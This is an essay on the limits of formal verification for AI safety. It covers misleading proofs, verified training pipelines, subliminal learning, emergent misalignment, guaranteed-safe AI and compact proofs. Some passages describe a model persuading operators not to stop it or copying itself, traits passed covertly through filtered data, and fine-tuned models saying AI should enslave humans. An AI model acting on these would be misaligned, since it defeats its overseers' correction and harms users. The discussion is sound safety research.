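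Reading a theorem's statement includes reading the definitions it uses. Suppose a developer publishes a proof that a training program is differentially private with ε = 0, but the file defines two datasets as adjacent only if they are identical. Every program would then count as private, including one that publishes all its data. Some theorems use long definitions. According to the Xena Project blog, the Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked those for the sporadic groups.

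The next questions are whether the code compiles and which axioms the proof uses. Lean can list the axioms, and any beyond its three standard ones need an explanation. For instance, a placeholder left in place of a proof appears in the list as an extra axiom. The last question is whether an independent checker also accepts the proof.

No single check catches every misleading proof. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built six misleading Lean files. All six compile, and most appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposes two, and rechecking the proof exposes one that had bypassed the kernel. The other three pass every automatic check, and only a person who reads the statement and definitions will notice the trick.

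Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied these questions to the website's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a Lean proof need not confirm the written argument that accompanies it. In one example, a user gave ChatGPT the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, with a proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

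Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. To bound a function's derivatives, one lemma in the paper uses four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version needs five. They argue that the Lean code doesn't verify every step in the paper, but they don't dispute the theorem that Lean checked or claim that the written proof is wrong.

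The same could happen with a report on verified training. The text might give ε = 2 for one stage, while the Lean code proves only ε = 3 for it and proves the overall guarantee in a different way. The overall guarantee would still hold, but anyone who reused the ε = 2 figure would be relying on an unproved claim.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

seL4 is an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, with a proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. The proof took 20 person-years and about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). For CompCert, the ratio was eight to one, as Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes.

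AI has made writing proofs much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented a complete Lean proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, which Claude wrote largely on its own in 11 days. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a joint project with the company Theorem that produced proofs about 123 open-source libraries.

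The project started from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test already contains a specification, that the program shouldn't crash, and the project turned this into a theorem about every input up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 test programs that the compiled code exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that stops the program if some condition is false). The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors and assume that a formal model of the processor and of Linux is accurate.

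OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in a widely used library for reading XML files. In a separate part of the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib compression follows the published standard.

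Unlike the zlib result, the 239 no-crash proofs don't show that a library's output is correct. A library that reads training data could drop the last record of every file and still meet the no-crash specification. The proofs also don't cover library functions that the fuzz tests never call, or inputs larger than 64 megabytes, a size that training data files often exceed.

### An estimate for a training stack

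Suppose the software for training a large model has 3 million lines of code, and 1% of them change every week. The table applies the ratios from the projects above to this software. The ratio of 250 lines of proof for every line that people have to trust comes from Signal's library, for which Chaudhuri and colleagues needed about 6.5 million lines of proof and 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model.

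| | Whole stack | One week's changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | 3,000,000 lines | 30,000 lines |
| Proof, at seL4's ratio | 69 million lines | 690,000 lines |
| Human work, at seL4's pace | 6,900 person-years | 69 person-years |
| AI writing time, at the pace of the Fermat proof | 58 days | 14 hours |
| Specifications and models to review | 276,000 lines | 2,760 lines |

This is only a rough guide, since mathematics and software need different kinds of proof, and a small change to the code can break many proofs elsewhere. Still, AI could plausibly write the proofs for one week's changes in less than a day, while keeping up with those changes by hand would take about 3,600 people working full time.

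Checking the proofs should be manageable too. Con-leche checks Lean's mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds. At that speed, 69 million lines would take about 46 minutes. However, de Moura warns that the current approach to external checking doesn't scale to developments of this size. The proofs also need maintenance when the tools change, as when a new release of Lean broke two of the 26 files at Artificial Wasteland.

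Reviewing 2,760 lines of specification a week may be harder for a small team than it sounds, because the ratio behind that figure comes from an encryption library whose required properties researchers had already studied for years. Much of a training stack has no such specification.

### Which parts to verify first

It makes sense to start with code that changes slowly and has a short, exact specification. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* similarly recommends widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines as lower-risk targets, with a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. In a training stack, good candidates include:

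- tokenisers and loss masks
- the code that saves, restores and converts model weights
- the random-number samplers and budget calculations for differential privacy
- the program that writes the hash chain during training
- graders for tasks with exact answers

The first two would address common faults. Of the 32 silent problems that Amazon's team reported in *Plumbline*, 21 involved wrong tokens or masks, wrong state after a restart, or errors in converting saved models. Some came from settings for a particular new model, so a proof about the general code would catch only some of them.

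GPU kernels and execution plans change too often for developers to verify all the software that produces them. Developers can instead check each new kernel or plan with a tool that stays the same, as Browne and colleagues did for kernels and TrainVerify does for plans. Verifying a plan takes hours, which is short enough to repeat whenever the plan changes. Experimental code for research on new training methods should probably be verified last, since it may not be used long enough to justify writing a specification.

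### Cheap proofs and scarce specifications

Kleppmann predicted that AI would make verification mainstream. He would rather have AI-written code with a proof than code written by hand, and nobody would need to review the proven code line by line. Experience since then supports him on the effort proofs require. One blockchain developer spent four person-weeks on a Rocq proof in July 2025 and now expects that AI agents could do more than 95% of such work (category.xyz, *finding bugs that frontier models miss*).

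Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. They cite a test in which a translator had to formalise the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The translator made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable from an impossible assumption. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

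Keles would stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties someone has proved. People used to assume that a verified system had a meaningful specification, because experts had spent years on it and others had reviewed it. That assumption is no longer safe now that AI can produce proofs in bulk.

The two views are compatible, and which one matters more depends on the component. The specification for an optimised kernel can be the slower program it replaces, and the specification for a library can be that it doesn't crash, which fuzz tests already check. For these components, most of the work goes away if proofs are easy to produce. For a quality filter or a reward for helpfulness, writing the specification remains the hard part.

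## Why a correct pipeline can still produce an unwanted model

Suppose every part of a training pipeline has a proof, and the developer can show that the proved program ran. Let D be the data, A the whole training procedure and A(D) the trained weights. A guarantee about the pipeline then has the form

for every D, if P(D) then Q(A(D))

where P is a condition on the data and Q is a condition on the weights. For example, P might require that no document contains a listed term. The table gives Q for the main kinds of proof that researchers have completed so far. Some of these proofs compare two training runs, so Q also refers to the weights from the other run.

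| Subject of the proof | What it establishes about the trained weights |
| --- | --- |
| Gradients and execution plans | They are the weights that the declared steps produce, apart from rounding |
| Non-interference | They would be the same if the restricted records were different |
| Differential privacy | One record changes the probability of any result by a limited amount |
| Poisoning certificates | The answer to a given input stays the same if at most k records change |
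| Convergence | The gradient or the loss is below a stated number |
| Generalisation bounds | The average error on similar data is below a stated number |

Each guarantee describes either how the weights were produced or a limit on some number. A deceptive model could satisfy all of them. To prove from such a guarantee that the model is honest, one would have to show that no dataset with property P produces a dishonest model. A single counterexample refutes that, and since 2025 researchers have built several datasets that pass a strict filter and still give a model an unwanted trait.

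### Trying to write the missing formula

A natural attempt at "does not deceive" is

for every prompt x, if the model's answer to x asserts s, then the model believes s

A rule that a model may assert only what it believes is hard to write as a formula about weights. "Believes" would have to stand for an exact condition on the numbers inside the network, and there is no accepted one. Requiring the model's statements to be true instead doesn't work, because that would treat honest mistakes as deception.

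"Accepts correction" is harder to specify than it looks. A precise requirement would be that the model's next action is to halt whenever its input contains a valid stop signal, and for a small enough system someone could prove that this holds. But a model could meet this requirement and still persuade its operators not to send the signal, or start a copy of itself on another machine before they do. Ruling that out requires a description of the operators and the other machines, which the weights don't contain.

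### Traits that survive a filter

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it generate training data such as sequences of numbers. They then removed every output that referred to the trait and used the rest to fine-tune a "student" that started as a copy of the same model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students trained on the numbers chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Broadly misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment, even after Cloud, Le and colleagues had removed numbers with negative associations.

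A short calculation suggests why the content of the data may not matter. Suppose the student starts with weights w and the teacher has weights w + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the weights. If training reduces half the squared difference between the two outputs, a step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. To see whether this change points towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

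dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

A squared length is never negative, so a small training step toward the teacher's outputs can't take the student further from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for students that share the teacher's starting parameters. The theorem doesn't show that the trait will become strong enough to notice, and text sampled from the teacher gives a noisier signal than its exact outputs.

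Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, used a filter simple enough to verify completely. It kept an output only if every character was a digit, a space, a comma, a full stop or a hyphen. They trained a teacher to prefer owls, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the teacher's filtered numbers, then trained another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and so on for ten generations. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. (The team picked two of its three chains because an unusually large share of the teacher's outputs passed the filter, so other teachers might give different rates.)

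Every record in those training sets met the filter's specification. Correct gradients and a correct execution plan would not have helped, since they would only have ensured that the student learned from the numbers as intended. Non-interference failed. A teacher with no fondness for owls would have written different numbers, so the training data depended on the trait even though no record mentioned it. A developer who tracks provenance could therefore keep out the outputs of untested models. Gisler and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence, along with testing the teacher itself.

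Their own experiment used ordinary sentences instead of numbers. Teacher models that favored a particular animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences, and a language model discarded any paraphrase that changed the original meaning. When the sentences had nothing to do with animals, students of a teacher that favored dolphins preferred dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. The effect was still 18.1 points when the same kind of teacher paraphrased sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures". It was much weaker for some animals, such as wolves (2.1 points), and was not statistically significant for owls.

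A model may be able to pass a trait to another model by selecting its training data rather than writing it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites work in which this happened. If it also happens in practice, a biased quality classifier could pass its bias to a model by choosing among documents that people wrote, and a proof that the filter applied its threshold correctly would still hold.

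### How fragile the effect is

The strongest reason for doubt comes from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). In LoRA, a setting called the rank determines how much the small added matrices can express. In the paper's experiments, subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. At rank 32, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

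This makes the effect less worrying for developers who train all of a model's weights, but the question remains open for commercial models. The effect appears reliably in several OpenAI models that researchers fine-tune through the company's own service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. A fragile trait can also be hard to find. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, their tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but the students' internal activity still showed a shift in the teacher's direction. The team also measured the shift in a tenth-generation student that had its usual system prompt. Adding that shift to the original model made it mention owls, even without the prompt. Testing the students only without their usual prompt would therefore have missed a trait that returned when the prompt was restored.

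Researchers have also traced the signal to particular tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token became when the teacher had the trait. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the difference in sequences from an owl-loving teacher, and 71% in those from a teacher that gave malicious responses. Earlier work had found that leaving such tokens out of the loss weakens the transfer. This suggests masking every token that the teacher and an unbiased copy would choose differently, a rule a developer could specify exactly and verify. But applying it requires an unbiased copy, so the developer has to know which trait to look for or already have a model they trust.

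### Narrow training, broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used training data with an obvious flaw, unlike the harmless-looking data in subliminal learning, but the resulting behaviour went far beyond that flaw. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

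A filter for insecure code would have caught this dataset. However, the team also trained a model on the same insecure code with requests in which the user wanted it for a computer-security class, and that model showed almost no broad misalignment. No condition on the code alone can distinguish the two datasets, so P would have to describe what the code implies about the assistant's intentions towards the user. The usual pipeline properties don't distinguish them either, because both datasets could have valid licences and no repeats, and the correct loss mask would cover the same answers.

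The outcome also depends on the model that fine-tuning starts from. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning is broad but uneven across questions, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear. The paper also tested different learning schedules on one fine-tuning task, and none produced a clearly better-behaved model with a similar or lower training loss. A proof that training reached a low loss would therefore not have protected against misalignment.

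### Checking actions instead of weights

If nobody can write Q for the weights, one option is to check the model's proposed actions without explaining the model itself. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people could require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof with each recommended action. They are confident in this approach because no intelligence, however great, can prove a mathematical falsehood. A proof checker can still accept a falsehood by mistake, as Lean's kernel did in 2026. Tegmark and Omohundro consider their approach the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

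*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

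Take an AI that controls the water flowing into a tank, which must always hold between 20 and 100 litres. The world model is that the drain removes between 2 and 4 litres a minute. If the tank holds h litres and the AI proposes adding u litres over the next minute, the verifier accepts only if

h + u − 4 ≥ 20 and h + u − 2 ≤ 100

When the tank holds 95 litres, the checker accepts a proposal to add 6, because the drain will remove 2 to 4 litres and leave 97 to 99. It rejects a proposal to add 8, which could bring the level to 101. The proof works for any network that makes the proposals, even one whose proposals would flood the building, so nobody needs to know how the developer trained it. But if the drain clogs, adding 6 litres brings the level to 101 and the tank overflows, even though the theorem about the world model is still true.

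Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to account for the possibility that the world model is wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, if ε is one in 10,000 per minute, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 37% after 10,000 minutes, or about a week. Long-term guarantees therefore need extremely reliable world models.

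The framework also needs specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write one for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. The specification could instead forbid advice the AI believes is harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. They see the same difficulty in requiring that an AI never lies or always follows instructions. An approximate measure of harm may fail once a capable system optimises against it. They hope AI will help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates give different results.

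Advocates of formal verification still think it is worth trying, partly because testing is weak. ChatGPT was tested for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

### Can anyone specify the physical world?

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a model of the physical world good enough to extend their guarantees to it. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain faults in the code but didn't show that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to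 software.

Biology is much harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make dangerous sequences. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a person would also require measurements to start from, and Google's map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes the biology required as a thousand years of progress.

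A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that Dickson was arguing against a stronger proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. One of their examples is a machine that provably can't synthesise certain listed pathogens, and proving this doesn't require simulating a human body. The commenter is right about feasibility, but the narrower guarantee has the same weakness as a filter for listed terms, because an AI could design a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

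Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more ambitious reply, arguing that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model should be possible too. This doesn't seem to follow. An attacker needs only one plan to work, perhaps after several failures, but the guarantee has to cover every action the verifier accepts, so it may need a much better model than the attack does. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

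Supporters also argue that engineers don't have to verify the world as it is, because they can design new systems with proof in mind. That works best for software and hardware under one organisation's control. Proving that a program won't damage other people's systems is harder, even when everything involved is software. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe that server, including the bug.

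Dickson also expected AI to give major help with such proofs only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. He accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, and by 2026 it could write proofs with millions of lines. His doubts about models and specifications have held up better. He also objected that users can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. For software, attestation can now provide some evidence that it does, but this requires trusting the chip's maker.

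### What became of ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple founded at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan in early 2024 was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

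In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's plan to develop specialised AI models and moved that work's £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than he expected, so ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities planned for the specialised ones. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In the May 2026 version of the programme's thesis, she considers timely agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and makes cybersecurity the first application. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

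ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also says that the programme has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Its original case assumed that developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market, an assumption ARIA now considers disproved. A gatekeeper can't protect people from a copy of the model that someone runs without it.

ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its reason, rather than any failure to model the physical world, so none of this proves Dickson right. But the new focus is close to what he thought formal verification could do well. One of Dalrymple's candidate demonstrations was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems, which would protect people from attacks by an AI without proving anything about the AI. Some researchers are still pursuing the broader goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and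 Adapt Reliably* (2026), for example, proposes agents that learn a world model that a verifier can analyse, and that correct the model as they gain experience.

### Proofs about the finished network

A developer can also try to prove something about one particular set of weights, regardless of how training produced them. The most common target is robustness. A classifier is robust at an input x if

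‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies class(x′) = class(x), for every x′

so that no small change to the input changes its answer. Suppose a tiny network answers "yes" when the score

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

is positive, and x can be anything from −0.6 to 0.6. Each ReLU is then between 0 and 0.6. If the verifier considers them separately, it has to allow for both being 0.6, which gives a score of −0.2, so it can't certify the answer. But when x is positive, the second ReLU is zero, and when x is negative, the first one is. In both cases the score is at least 0.4, and the answer is always "yes".

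Splitting into cases makes the result exact, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU that the verifier can't show in advance to be always on or always off. Fifty such ReLUs can produce as many as 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Practical tools avoid most of these cases, but the largest K2 model has roughly 100,000 times as many parameters as the networks in the standard benchmarks for these tools.

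Apart from scale, another obstacle is that robustness is harder to define for text than for images. Slightly changing each pixel of an image should not change a model's answer, but adding the word "not" to a request usually should. A model can also be perfectly robust and still deceive people, if it does so in the same way however they phrase a question.

For networks that control machines, it is clearer what to prove. Ammann's programme is interested in certificates such as Lyapunov functions, which assign a number to every state of a system. If the controller always makes that number fall until the system reaches its target, the system is stable. Such a function can be very hard to find, but developers can train a second network to propose one and check it with a small, trusted program. The check still depends on a world model to predict the next state.

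### Compact proofs

For a language model, a proof might be able to use an understanding of how the network works. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on very small transformers that read a list of numbers and return the largest. If there are 64 possible numbers and each list has four, one could prove the model's accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million. If each list has 20 numbers, there are more than 10³⁶ lists, which is far too many to test.

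If researchers have worked out that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it, they can prove a minimum accuracy with far less work than trying every list. How much attention a number gets depends on that number and on the last one in the list, so they can check combinations of three numbers (the last, the largest and a competitor) and use these to calculate the worst case for whole lists. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, such combinations.

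*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test of any explanation of how a network works. Such a test is badly needed because, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. With a compact proof, a wrong explanation leads to a weak bound rather than a false one.

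The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. Real weights contain many small irregularities that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer, and these worst cases compound from one part of the network to the next, as in bounds on rounding error. The team suggests estimating the typical case instead, but those estimates would no longer be guarantees.

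Later work has stayed small in scale. Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that learn how to combine rearrangements of five objects. They proved that 45% of the networks they trained were at least 95% accurate, and their method was about three times faster than checking every case. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a different approach, in which a program extracts the algorithm a network has learned, rewrites it in Python and proves it correct in Dafny. His example was a network that adds numbers. We can write down the right answers for all these tasks, but not for honesty.

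### Whether anyone will understand a large network

Compact proofs for frontier models would require a detailed account of how those models work, and two of the leading interpretability teams have stopped making such an account their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Anthropic's team followed on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this method, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

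Even a partial understanding of a model's internals can expose problems that a pipeline proof would miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had given backdoors, emergent misalignment or subliminally learned traits. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A clean audit is evidence about the behaviours the auditor looked for, but the auditor may have missed others.

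Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is more hopeful that neural networks can be fully understood. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were interpretable, but ordinary improvements to the model's design made at least 99% of them easy to interpret. He believes that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

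If he is right, researchers might eventually identify the neurons that represent what a model takes to be true. They could then write "the model never asserts what it represents as false" as a formula about particular numbers in the network. They would still have to show that those neurons track the model's beliefs, even if training has pushed the model to hide them, and then prove the formula for every possible prompt.
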